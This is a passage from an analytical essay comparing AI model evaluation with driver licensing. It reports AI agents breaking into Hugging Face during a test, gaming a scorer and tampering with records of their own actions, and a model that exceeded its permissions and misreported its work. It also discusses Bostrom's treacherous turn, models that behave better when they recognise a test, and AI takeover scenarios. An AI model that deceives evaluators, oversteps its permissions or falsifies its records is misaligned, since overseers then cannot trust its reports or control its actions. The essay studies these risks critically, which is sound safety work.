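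Caution can also keep people from learning that they are too cautious. In Gans's model, a careful user hands over a task only if a pessimistic estimate of the system's error is low enough for the stakes, and she gets feedback only on the tasks she hands over. If an update makes the system good at something she has ruled out, she never finds out unless she gives it a similar task. Gans calls this an abstention trap. His result assumes that updates never make a system worse at anything, but real updates sometimes do.

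People can often escape the trap without relying on the system. The clinic manager could have the assistant check prescriptions for a few months while a pharmacist kept checking them too, and then compare the results. The comparison would quickly show if the assistant were only 70% accurate, but it would take far longer, by the rule of three, to rule out a rare, deadly mistake.

### When generalising is sound

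A success is good evidence about the next task when the inputs are similar in the ways that affect the system. People judge this similarity poorly from appearances, as the two football questions show. Driving along a motorway and leaving it by a slip road may look like the same skill, but Caches to Caches points out that merging requires much better predictions of what other drivers will do. Gans expects users who keep to a narrow routine with standard forms to learn fairly quickly where a system works, and users who ask it for all sorts of things to learn this slowly.

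Mistakes on the new task should also do about as much harm as mistakes on the old one. If a mistake does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good, an assistant needs to be right 91% of the time to be worth using, so one that is right 95% of the time is good enough. If a mistake does 99 times as much harm, the assistant needs to be right 99% of the time, and a 95% record no longer justifies using it.

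It also helps to know how the system fails. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a calculator, which is nothing like a person, but people rely on it without hesitation because they know what it can and cannot do. Users could trust an AI system in a similar way if they had a tested list of the tasks it gets wrong and someone rechecked the list after every update.

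## Being able to do a task and choosing to do it properly

A list of the tasks that an AI system cannot do gives no warning about the tasks that it can do properly but sometimes doesn't. The fourth premise of the licence argument is that whoever can do a task well will do it properly. Traffic researchers have compared drivers' skill with their safety for decades, and their results do not support this premise.

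### Skilled drivers and safe drivers

In *Driver behavior*, Leonard Evans (2004) distinguishes *driver performance*, what a driver can do, from *driver behaviour*, what a driver does. Reaction time and control of the car are part of performance, and choice of speed is part of behaviour. Researchers can measure performance in a simulator or on a test track. Evans points out that they cannot measure behaviour there, because it is what people do on ordinary trips, so they know much less about it.

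Ordinary driving is also self-paced, meaning drivers decide how difficult to make it. Someone who gets better at handling a car may use the extra skill to go faster, overtake in tighter gaps or talk on the phone. Better equipment can have the same effect. Antilock brakes performed impressively on test tracks, but on the road they were associated with a large increase in rollovers and did not bring the safety expected from the track results.

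In the early 1970s the US road safety agency considered a "Master Driver's License", which would have given privileges to people with proven high skill. *On-the-road driving records of licensed race drivers* (Williams and O'Neill, 1974) compared the records on ordinary roads of racing drivers, who had already proved their skill, with those of other drivers of the same age and sex. The racing drivers, in Florida, New York and Texas, held national competition licences from the Sports Car Club of America. In all three states they had more crashes per driver. They also had more speeding violations, other moving violations, and non-moving violations such as parking offences.

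The racing drivers said they drove more than the others, but according to *Driver Behavior* (1991), a chapter from an earlier book by Evans, this explains only part of the difference in crashes. The study cannot show whether racing skill led people to drive aggressively or whether people who like risk took up racing. The racing drivers might even have crashed more without their training, though Evans thinks this unlikely. Whichever explanation is right, an authority that chose drivers for a special licence by skill would have picked a group with more crashes than average.

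Crash rates by age also suggest that skill is not the main factor in driving safely. Per mile driven, 40-year-olds had about a sixth as many severe crashes as 20-year-olds, even though younger drivers see better and react faster. Experience may account for some of this, but Evans doubts it could explain more than a small part of such a large difference.

Skill seems to help when drivers cannot use it to go faster. Helsinki's bus and tram drivers worked to fixed schedules, and their crash rates were strongly related to their scores on performance tests. A study of bus drivers in Calgary found something similar, while a British one found no statistically significant effect. A test of ability is therefore a better guide to safety when someone else decides how the work is done. Such a test is more useful for an AI system with a narrow routine, such as a shuttle that follows one route at a set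 speed, than for an AI agent that chooses how to reach its goal, as an ordinary motorist does.

### The treacherous turn

AI researchers use the terms capability and propensity for what Evans calls performance and behaviour. Tests can reveal a bad propensity. A model that tends to skip safety checks will probably skip some during testing, just as many bad drivers make mistakes in front of the examiner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a harder case, in which a system with bad aims behaves well in tests to hide them.

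*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes a scenario in which AI systems run trains, cars and military drones, and occasionally kill someone. Investigators blame errors of judgement, so engineers build smarter systems, which have fewer accidents. After years of such data, people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. By the time researchers test a far more general system in a closed environment, those who predicted disaster have been wrong many times, and whole industries depend on the technology. The new system behaves well, and its behaviour improves as it becomes more intelligent, so the researchers release it, with catastrophic results.

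Bostrom calls this the *treacherous turn*. The reasoning behind it goes as follows:

1. A system has a goal that conflicts with what its developers want.
2. It is intelligent enough to predict that they will change it or shut it down if they find out.
3. While they can still do that, behaving well serves its goal better than defying them.
4. It therefore behaves well, and a more intelligent system does so more convincingly.
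5. The developers take this as evidence of safety and give it more freedom.
6. Once nobody can stop it, good behaviour no longer serves its goal, and it stops behaving well.

A little probability shows what this does to a clean test record. Let s be the probability, before any testing, that a system is safe. Let m be the probability that it will behave well only while people are testing it, and f the probability that it is faulty in a way that each test reveals with probability d. After n clean tests, the probability that it is safe is

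s / (s + m + f(1 − d)ⁿ).

As n grows, the last term disappears and the probability approaches s / (s + m). Suppose s is 90%, m is 1%, f is 9%, and each test has an even chance of revealing an ordinary fault. Ten clean tests raise the probability that the system is safe to 98.9%, and a million more would leave it at 98.9%. The tests have almost ruled out ordinary faults, but the probability that the system is only pretending has risen slightly, from 1% to 1.1%. The rule of three doesn't account for this possibility, since it applies only if the system behaves in tests as it will in use.

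People therefore disagree about the size of m. Bostrom's argument applies only to a system that has lasting goals of its own, understands its situation and will later have an opportunity worth waiting for. Sceptics can reply that language models learn from human text and from training on tasks people set, and show little sign of waiting for a chance to seize power. In 2025 OpenAI said it had no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly "flip a switch" and begin significantly harmful scheming, though it expected the danger to grow. If m is one in a million, the limit it places on confidence hardly matters.

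If a dangerous system would also behave well, no amount of good behaviour could prove that a system is safe, and people might already have built a dangerous one without knowing. But this holds only if the system hides the danger almost perfectly. A system that showed dangerous behaviour in one test out of a hundred would be unlikely to get through 300 tests undetected, provided that the tests were independent and the testers noticed the behaviour when it occurred. Varied and unexpected tests are therefore more useful than repetitions of a familiar one.

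Some versions of the turn need no deception at first. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It gives useful answers and earns money until it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more completely. Its earlier good behaviour was sincere, so looking for lies would have found nothing. *Truth and Advantage*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly describes an AI that gains new ways of working things out until it reaches a truth its developers would rather it had not reached. Such versions need a goal that the developers have specified badly and a system that keeps finding new ways to pursue it. To answer them, a defender would have to limit how the system may pursue its goal, or test it again whenever it becomes more capable.

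### Karnofsky's analogies

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky wishes AI safety research were like car safety research. A crash test gives a fairly good idea of what will happen in a real crash, and a fault that tests miss usually causes only a handful of accidents before the maker recalls the car. Karnofsky expects tests of advanced AI to be less informative, and uses several analogies to explain why.

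The cyclist Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times while testers caught many of his rivals using drugs. More than five years after his last win, an investigation concluded that he had used drugs throughout his career. In Karnofsky's analogy, developers retrain a deceptive AI system and then see fewer deceptive acts. The system may have become more honest or better at deceiving them, or it may deceive them only when it expects to get away with it. The analogy holds only if the system can predict what testers will notice. Karnofsky points out that a system that deceives only when it can escape detection might still be useful if auditors checked enough of its real work. Researchers may also learn to detect deception from a model's internal workings, but they cannot yet do this reliably.

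Two of King Lear's daughters flatter him while he is dividing up his kingdom and turn on him once they have it. An AI system might likewise behave well whenever people are in control, but act differently if it can recognise that they no longer are. Developers could simulate situations in which people have lost control and train the system to behave well in them, but this may fail if the system can distinguish simulations from real situations. They can also give the system small opportunities to misbehave and observe what it does, though it might ignore those and wait for a larger one.

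Karnofsky gives the example of Volkswagen, which programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only in laboratory tests. On the road, the engines gave off up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. He guesses that regulators found out by testing cars on the road and working out what the software did. Both methods may be impossible with an AI system, because nobody should give one a real chance to overpower people, and its workings may be too hard to understand. The dishonesty in the Volkswagen case came from the manufacturer, not from a machine with its own goals, so a regulator who relies on an AI developer's tests also has to consider that the developer may be dishonest.

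Two other analogies concern systems that do not yet exist. Studying today's models to learn about stronger ones may be like testing human medicines only on mice, if stronger systems differ from weaker ones in ways that matter for safety. Karnofsky expected that problem to be temporary, and the tests of 2025 and 2026 have since given researchers more of the behaviour they wanted to study. Preparing for systems far beyond human ability may be like preparing to meet extraterrestrials, but Karnofsky is not highly confident that systems will or won't become that capable.

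He also borrows an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must choose an adult to run it, using only interviews and trial tasks. Some applicants want to help, some want to please the child, and some want the money. All of them may do well in the interview. The applicants understand the test better than the child does, whereas a driving examiner usually understands it better than the learner. The analogy therefore applies to AI systems only where their abilities exceed those of the people and tools checking them.

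### Whether models notice that someone is testing them

The Armstrong and Lear analogies both apply only to a system that can tell a test from real use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness and have found a good deal of it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) tested 12 models on telling real use from evaluations drawn from 13 benchmarks. Their AUC was above 0.75, where guessing would give 0.5. The paper also describes an earlier benchmark, which found AUCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' tasks.

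Models do not always mention it when they detect a test. According to *EvalDetectBench*, the output of models that do not reason in writing mentions being tested less than 1% of the time, but their behavior does not clearly suggest that they are unaware of it. Counting such remarks therefore gives only a lower bound on how often models recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead examined the internal activity of six openly available models. A simple statistical classifier could use this activity to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use with an AUC above 0.7. The classifier may have partly relied on differences in style, and a model that registers a difference does not necessarily act on it.

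OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives more direct evidence that models do act on it. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, looked for *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They found them in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They then trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. Across 26 varied evaluations, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

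The training also made the models more likely to recognise a test. When the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the models' written reasoning, covert actions became more common, and when they added such thoughts, covert actions became rarer. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test. In conversations that resembled ordinary use, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%, though OpenAI warns that it measured this differently, so the two improvements are not directly comparable.

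These results support one step of the treacherous turn, that models can behave better because they recognise a test. They do not show that the models had long-term plans. A model may have learned that certain kinds of prompt call for careful behaviour, much as a driver checks the mirrors more often when an examiner is in the car. Either way, the model may behave worse in use than it did in the test. Ordinary training for greater capability also made models more aware of being tested, so OpenAI expects the problem to get worse if training methods don't change.

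### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later gave three outside researchers access to the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI described as highly persistent.

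Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of unintended faults in the evaluation. They looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and the main motive for the attack seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board still joined the attack, partly because they expected it to help the others.

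This was *overstepping*, which means pursuing a task by unauthorised means. A courier who speeds to make a delivery on time oversteps. If he also alters the van's speed records, that is *concealment*. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset also showed a clear interest in tampering with records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in some instances, though every case the investigators saw was a small test.

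The agents always said they tampered to fool the scorer rather than people, and they seemed uninterested in hiding the written reasoning where they discussed it. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In a typical example of the worst cases the investigators found, an agent gave a misleading description of a harmful software change. But a false record can mislead people even if the agent that wrote it meant to fool only the scorer.

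The incident only partly fits Bostrom's story. The AI in his story behaves well until it has power, whereas these agents misbehaved during a test and discussed it openly among themselves. Knowing about the test did not restrain them, because they were trying to pass it. They were more like a learner driver who bribes the examiner than one who drives carefully until the examiner gets out. They were also wrong about the scorer, which did not run the check they went to such lengths to defeat.

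These findings are not conclusive. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, though they say such agents are often unreliable. More sophisticated tampering would also have been harder to find. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future inquiries to cover both questions and accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

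### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, even though it had improved in other ways. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests, the model tended to exceed its permissions without checking back. In some tests it also did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor did.

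NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. Persistence is a strength in most capability tests, but it becomes dangerous when the only way to finish a task is to break a rule, as with the impossible assignments given to the agents in July. More persistence may have made GPT-6.1 Astra overstep more, just as more skill may lead a driver to take tighter gaps, but the reports do not establish this.

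The model overstepped by going beyond its permission, but its inaccurate accounts may or may not have been deliberate concealment, since a model can also misreport its work because it has lost track of what it did. The news reports include neither rates nor examples, so outsiders cannot judge how much was deceit. Users would need protection from both overstepping and concealment. Clearer limits and compulsory confirmation may reduce overstepping, but concealment requires checking the work without relying on the model's own account.

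The decision also gives some support to defenders of testing. OpenAI tested the model for bad propensities as well as capabilities, found some, and did not release it, so testing can catch misconduct that a system fails to hide. But the case is evidence against the fourth premise, because the evaluators needed separate tests of conduct and could not infer conduct from how well the model worked.

### What restrains people after the test

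Human candidates also behave better when someone is watching. The Virginia teenagers had far fewer crashes and near misses with a parent beside them than in their first months alone. If a pass is weak evidence about an AI system because the system may have behaved well just for the test, the same is true of a person. Society licenses people anyway, partly because it expects other things to restrain them afterwards.

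Fear of injury is one reason to drive carefully, and an AI system lacks it. But the racing drivers could also be injured on ordinary roads, and they still crashed more than other drivers. Evans describes a study of sober drivers in Adelaide that shows the danger of speeding. The risk of a crash that put someone in hospital roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above the 60 km/h limit.

The threat of punishment also has only a partial effect. In 1974 the United States lowered the speed limit on its rural interstate highways, which had been 70 mph in most places, to 55. Average speed fell only from 63.4 mph to 57.6. The slower driving still helped reduce deaths per mile, which fell by about a third, although the oil crisis had changed other things about driving too. Evans notes that many motorists obey a limit only if they believe that the police enforce it.

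Developers can punish a model in a sense, by retraining it or withdrawing it, and an authority could set conditions for restoring its access later. But Bostrom argues that the threat of such measures leads a system to hide its aims. OpenAI makes the same point with the example of a person who gets caught cheating and learns only to be more careful next time. Punishment works best when detection is likely, for both people and AI systems. AI agents are easier to monitor than drivers because developers can record everything an agent does, which few drivers would accept. The events of July show that developers must also keep those records out of the agent's reach.

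Reputation gives people a reason to behave well because a bad one can hurt them later. A bus driver with a string of crashes, for example, will struggle to find another job. A new version of an AI model may behave quite differently from the old one, so a bad reputation is more useful when it attaches to the company that made both. This can make the company careful, but it gives the model no obvious reason to behave well when the company isn't monitoring it.

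Conscience should restrain people even when nobody is watching. In 1949, Tillmann and Hobbs compared 96 Canadian taxi drivers who had had at least four crashes each with 100 who had had none. They concluded that "a man drives as he lives", meaning that people who were cautious and considerate in private life drove that way too. According to *Driver Behavior*, the evidence was weak because the interviewers could often guess which group a driver belonged to. Still, many people believe that character carries over from one part of life to another, and the screening of people who handle nuclear weapons is based on that belief.

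OpenAI tried something similar in its training against deception, teaching models to reason from principles instead of only penalising bad results. But knowing the principles may not be enough. *Driver Behavior* remarks that few people would blame crime on too little study of ethics, and most of the July agents attacked Hugging Face despite recognising that it was wrong. At least one refused, calling the activity malicious. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a reader asked for the agent's name so that people could honour it. One known refusal among hundreds of agents is not much to rely on, and nobody has shown that the same agent would refuse again.

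A licensing authority doesn't have to know which of these restraints keeps drivers careful, because it can see roughly how well people behave when driving alone from decades of crash and conviction records. A defender of the fourth premise would need similar records of AI systems doing real work, collected through unannounced checks that the systems could neither predict nor alter.

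## Many identical copies and failures that cannot be undone

Even a good record of an AI system's conduct does not show how much harm the system would do if it failed. The fifth premise of the licence argument is that one mistaken licence can do only limited harm. This is nearly always true for a person, because an examiner who passes a bad driver puts one bad driver on the road. But an authority that approves an AI model approves every copy of it, and all the copies have the same faults.

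### A fault in every copy

If a model fails at one task in a million and its copies together do ten million tasks a day, they will average ten failures a day. Someone who gives the model 20 tasks a day would wait about 137 years, on average, to see a failure.

Each row of the table describes a model that averages ten failures a day, which may be fewer than people would cause doing the same work. The average doesn't show whether the failures happen separately or all at once.

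| Cause of the failures | What users would see |
|---|---|
| Unrelated accidents | 4 to 17 failures on nearly every day, and more than 30 about once in 34,000 years |
| A shared fault, triggered on one day in 1,000 | No failures for about 2.7 years on average, then 10,000 in a day |
| A shared fault, triggered on one day in 100,000 | No failures for about 270 years on average, then a million in a day |

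Engineers call it a *common-mode failure* when many units fail together because they share a flaw. Ambulances and repair crews that easily handle ten accidents a day may be unable to handle 10,000 in one afternoon.

A shared fault can also go unnoticed while the copies complete a huge number of tasks. If its trigger occurs on one day in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that it will not occur in the first 100 days. In that case, the copies will have finished a billion tasks without a failure, and the 3/n bound would put the failure rate at no more than three in a billion, although the true average is over 300 times higher. The bound is wrong because it counts every task as a separate trial, but the fault has had only 100 chances to appear, one each day.

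People can also fail together, as they do on an icy morning, but some drivers slow down, some stay at home, and some have driven on ice for years. Lohn argues that this diversity gives some protection against failures across a whole fleet, but also makes it too slow and expensive to test every human operator in depth. Half-hour first road tests for the 136,643 young people in the Ohio study would have taken about 68,000 hours. An authority could spend all those hours testing one AI model. Lohn considers this opportunity for deep testing, together with the risk of failure across the fleet, a main reason why software standards currently suit AI better than standards for human operators.

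### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that cars froze mid-ride across the city. Videos showed several stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. One man told Fortune (2025) that five of them were crowding the junction outside his apartment.

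According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday. Sometimes, though, a car sends a request for confirmation before it goes. The power cut produced so many of these requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute. If a small power cut produces 20 a minute, every car gets a prompt answer. A large one that produces 90 a minute adds 30 a minute to the queue, so after an hour 1,800 cars are waiting and a new request takes half an hour to answer. An examiner who tested any one of these cars at a dark junction on an ordinary day would have passed it, because the delay occurs only when many cars need the same remote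 staff at once.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) stresses a different shared weakness, which is that robotaxis can lose contact with the people who help them remotely when mobile phone networks fail, as they did in this power cut. Waymo's account doesn't mention this. It gives the number of dark signals the cars crossed but not the number where they stalled, so it doesn't provide a failure rate. Waymo also blames most of the gridlock on the failed lights, which is plausible because police had to direct traffic by hand.

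Stopping when in doubt is usually a safe way for one car to fail. It is less safe when many cars stop at once, and Axios raises the possibility of hundreds of stopped robotaxis causing obstructions during an earthquake, flood or fire.

### Whether different models fail differently

One precaution is to use models from several companies, so that a mistake by one model is not repeated everywhere. How well this works depends on how different the models' mistakes are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second set, of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

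Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An organisation that buys the two best models available may therefore get less protection than it expects.

These figures probably overstate the danger somewhat. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would also agree more often than chance. If the answer key contains mistakes, accurate models will appear to share errors when they are in fact right. Agreement between two models that are both wrong also says little about how often they are wrong together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that includes this:

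(cases where both are wrong with the same answer) / (cases where at least one is wrong).

Suppose two models each miss 10 questions out of 100. If they give the same wrong answer to five questions, the measure is 5/15, or 33%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both miss about one question, and the measure would be at most 1/19, or about 5%.

In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. On one of those questions, all 37 chose the same one of nine possible wrong answers. The models are old, and newer ones would probably get many of the 160 right.

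Shared mistakes matter most when one model checks another. As with separately written versions of aircraft software, a second check adds much less if it tends to fail on the same cases as the first. Two independent checkers that each miss one fault in 1,000 would together miss one in a million. If the second checker misses half the faults the first one misses, the pair misses one in 2,000. Kim and colleagues found this problem when they used one model to grade others. The grader scored models less accurate than itself too highly, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

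They also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not every rejection was a mistake. But if one model underrates an applicant, the others are likely to rate that applicant poorly too.

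### Correcting every copy at once

Defenders of AI systems can point out that identical copies make faults easier to correct. A developer that finds a fault in one car can fix it in all of them. Human drivers mostly learn from their own mistakes, and each year's new drivers repeat the mistakes of earlier ones.

The power cut supports much of this defence, because Waymo responded faster than any state could retrain all its human drivers. Three days afterwards, Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that Waymo said it was already sending every car an update with more information about regional power cuts, so that the cars would cross dark junctions more decisively.

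Waymo took nearly six hours to announce that it was suspending service after a power failure in San Francisco, though defenders say that a developer can stop a whole fleet within minutes. The power failed at about 1:09 p.m., according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025), a notice from a Thai cybersecurity team. Mission Local (2025) reported that Waymo announced the suspension a little after 7 p.m. The company may have needed much of that time to decide on the suspension rather than to carry it out. But it could not simply switch the cars off, because cars stopped in the road were the problem. It had them pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

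Waymo also had the advantage that anyone could see its failure. A model that missed one dangerous drug combination in 10,000 prescriptions might do so for months before anyone noticed a pattern, and all its copies would make the same mistake in the meantime.

An update can spread new faults as quickly as it removes old ones. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days. If its cars now send them less often, the software makes more decisions without human confirmation, and any flaw in how it makes them is present in every car.

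A developer can rely on later corrections only while a system can still receive them, and an update can itself remove that ability. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) gives the example of Viking 1, a NASA Mars lander designed to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, after the lander had spent six years on Mars, its battery was wearing out, and engineers sent an update to protect it. The update accidentally overwrote the software that aimed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further instructions, and NASA never regained contact. More checking on Earth might have caught the mistake.

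### Failures that allow no second attempt

Licensing new drivers assumes that society survives their mistakes and learns from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this assumption fails for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They distinguish a period before AI systems could kill everyone from the period after. Their supplement to the book, which a reader quotes in the LessWrong discussion *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, supports an argument along these lines:

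1. Before AI systems are powerful enough to kill everyone, people can observe failures and correct them.
2. Once AI systems are that powerful, a sufficiently bad failure leaves nobody to correct it.
3. Developers can therefore test their safety methods only on the weaker systems.
4. The weaker systems differ in an important way, because they have no realistic chance of taking over and the stronger ones do.
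5. The methods must therefore work the first time in conditions that nobody could test.

The supplement compares this to making a colleague called Bob the dictator of a country after trying him out as mock dictator of a town. The town's residents can still stop him, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. The treacherous turn also depends on this difference between being stoppable and not, whether or not Bob was sincere in the town.

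That argument doesn't show how likely the first attempt is to fail. Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, notes that a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since the water could be poisoned and the drinker would die before learning from the mistake. People drink it because poison is so unlikely. He adds that people sometimes succeed at difficult things the first time, such as the moon landing, by learning enough from similar work at lower stakes. Yudkowsky replies that engineers understand spacecraft far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI model, and they still lose some. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapour had leaked inside it during an 11-month flight that no test on Earth had reproduced.

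Carlsmith also asks whether a first critical try has to happen. He links the idea to the moment when AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried, and distinguishes four ways that moment could come about.

| Which AI systems would have to seek power | Carlsmith's view of whether people can prevent the situation |
|---|---|
| One system, acting alone | Possible, and worth working towards |
| Several systems that coordinate | Harder, though people might block their means of coordinating |
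| Several systems within a short time, without coordinating | Harder still, because blocking communication doesn't help |
| Several systems over a long time, without coordinating | Easier than over a short time, because people have longer to notice and respond |

If many copies misbehaved within a short time without coordinating, that would be a common-mode failure. Carlsmith gives the example of a war or natural disaster that makes seizing power more attractive to many systems at once. One system's attempt could also prompt others to join in. He doesn't say that the systems must be copies of one model, but copies with the same propensities seem especially likely to respond alike.

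### Whether smaller failures would give enough warning

Many researchers expect plenty of warning before a disaster. In the LessWrong discussion, an alignment researcher extends the story of Bob to many Bobs, each a little more capable than the last, doing the work of an intern, then a manager, then perhaps a mayor. Disaster would come as a surprise only if all of them hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He considers this highly unlikely and expects failures of increasing size first. If people failed to act on those, he writes, humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all".

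Events in 2026 support his prediction that warnings will come. The agents attacked Hugging Face while people could still investigate and respond, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in tests. In both cases, the systems failed to hide their misconduct.

Yudkowsky answers that gradual change doesn't guarantee enough time to learn. German troops entered France in 1940 one battalion at a time, but the French could not rebuild their defences between battalions. Other critics in the LessWrong discussion say developers already see growing failures and patch each one without fixing the underlying cause. A patch may also remove only the signs of a problem, as when OpenAI's training against deception made its models better at recognising tests.

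Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker systems, and Carlsmith accepts that a first critical try may come. A commenter on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* says the remaining dispute is about how much of what developers learn from weaker systems will still apply to stronger ones. Another commenter compares the problem to steering, which becomes dangerous when a system drifts off course faster than anyone can correct it. Waymo had six hours to act during a traffic jam, but a faster or better-hidden failure might leave less time.

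Nobody has measured how well the lessons would carry over, and neither side's historical examples can settle the question. A reviewer for Lawfare, a website on law and security, called the book's central thesis unproven for similar reasons. The reviewer thought the book had not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system. Even if the reviewer is right, the claim that the first attempt will be safe is also unproven, and a licensing authority would have to decide how much risk to accept.

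### How rare a failure has to be

The clinic manager's calculation about prescription checks, put in general form, shows why the acceptable failure rate falls as the possible harm rises. Let b be the benefit of doing a task properly, h the harm of failing at it, and p the chance of failure. The task is worth handing over only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

(1 − p)b > ph, so p < b / (b + h).

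When h is much larger than b, the limit is close to b/h, so a failure that does ten times as much harm must be ten times rarer. Supporting that limit takes ten times as much testing.

| Harm of one failure, compared with the benefit of one success | Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free trials needed, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 in 11 | About 30 |
| 1,000 times | About 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
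| 1 million times | About 1 in a million | About 3 million |
| 1 billion times | About 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

Safety standards follow a similar pattern. The four aviation targets that Lohn lists become 100 times stricter at each level. If regulators accepted the same expected harm at every level, they would be treating a failure at one level as 100 times worse than a failure at the level below. Car standards also consider how easily a driver could control the car after a failure. As cars drive themselves more, people are less able to step in, so some parts will need a stricter rating.

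When copies share a fault, h has to include the harm from all of them failing together. One stalled taxi delays a few people, and a city could tolerate that every day. Hundreds stalled during a fire could lead to deaths, so the acceptable rate for the shared fault is far lower than for an isolated one, even though each car fails in the same way.

Suppose an AI system would save a million lives if it worked and kill all eight billion people if it failed. If we count only people alive now, the chance of failure would have to be below about one in 8,000 for the expected number of lives saved to exceed the expected number lost. That limit would be higher if the benefits were larger, and lower if we also counted the future lives that extinction would prevent. The risk also accumulates with each new system. If each had an independent 1% chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving 50 of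 them would be about 60%.

By the rule of three, supporting a limit of one in 8,000 would take about 24,000 failure-free trials, and a failure in any of them could not be undone. The evidence would therefore have to come from weaker systems, with doubt about whether it carries over, or from a much better understanding of how the systems work. Otherwise people would have to reduce h by making sure that no AI system, and no set of copies, gains enough power to do that much harm.

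## Human drivers and self-driving cars compared

Driving is one of the few dangerous jobs in which anyone can check whether machines do less harm than people. Authorities have counted road deaths and injuries for decades, and self-driving cars have now driven enough miles for a comparison. Earlier, some writers argued that human drivers' safety record would be very hard to match.

### One fatal error in ten billion decisions

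In 2022, Google's self-driving project was thirteen years old and still hadn't reached a large scale, while AI systems that produce text and images were improving fast. Alyssa Vance's explanation in *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022) was that researchers usually judge an AI model by its average performance, but a self-driving car has to match people at avoiding rare disasters, which people do very well.

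Her estimate starts from one American road death per 100 million miles and assumes that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile:

100 million miles × 100 decisions per mile = 10 billion decisions per death.

That is a success rate of 99.99999999%, though Vance's post has one nine too many. She compares this with text-generation models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that were about 99.997% reliable, or one failure in about 33,000. On these figures, human drivers are about 300,000 times more reliable. Vance calls her numbers rough but is confident that any reasonable version would show people to be far more reliable.

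Readers of the post found several problems with the estimate. Most of the 100 decisions it assumes a driver makes per mile are small rather than life-or-death, and a driver who drifts towards the next lane can steer back a second later. Vance's figure for drivers therefore includes only uncorrected errors that led to a death, while the figure for text models includes every bad output.

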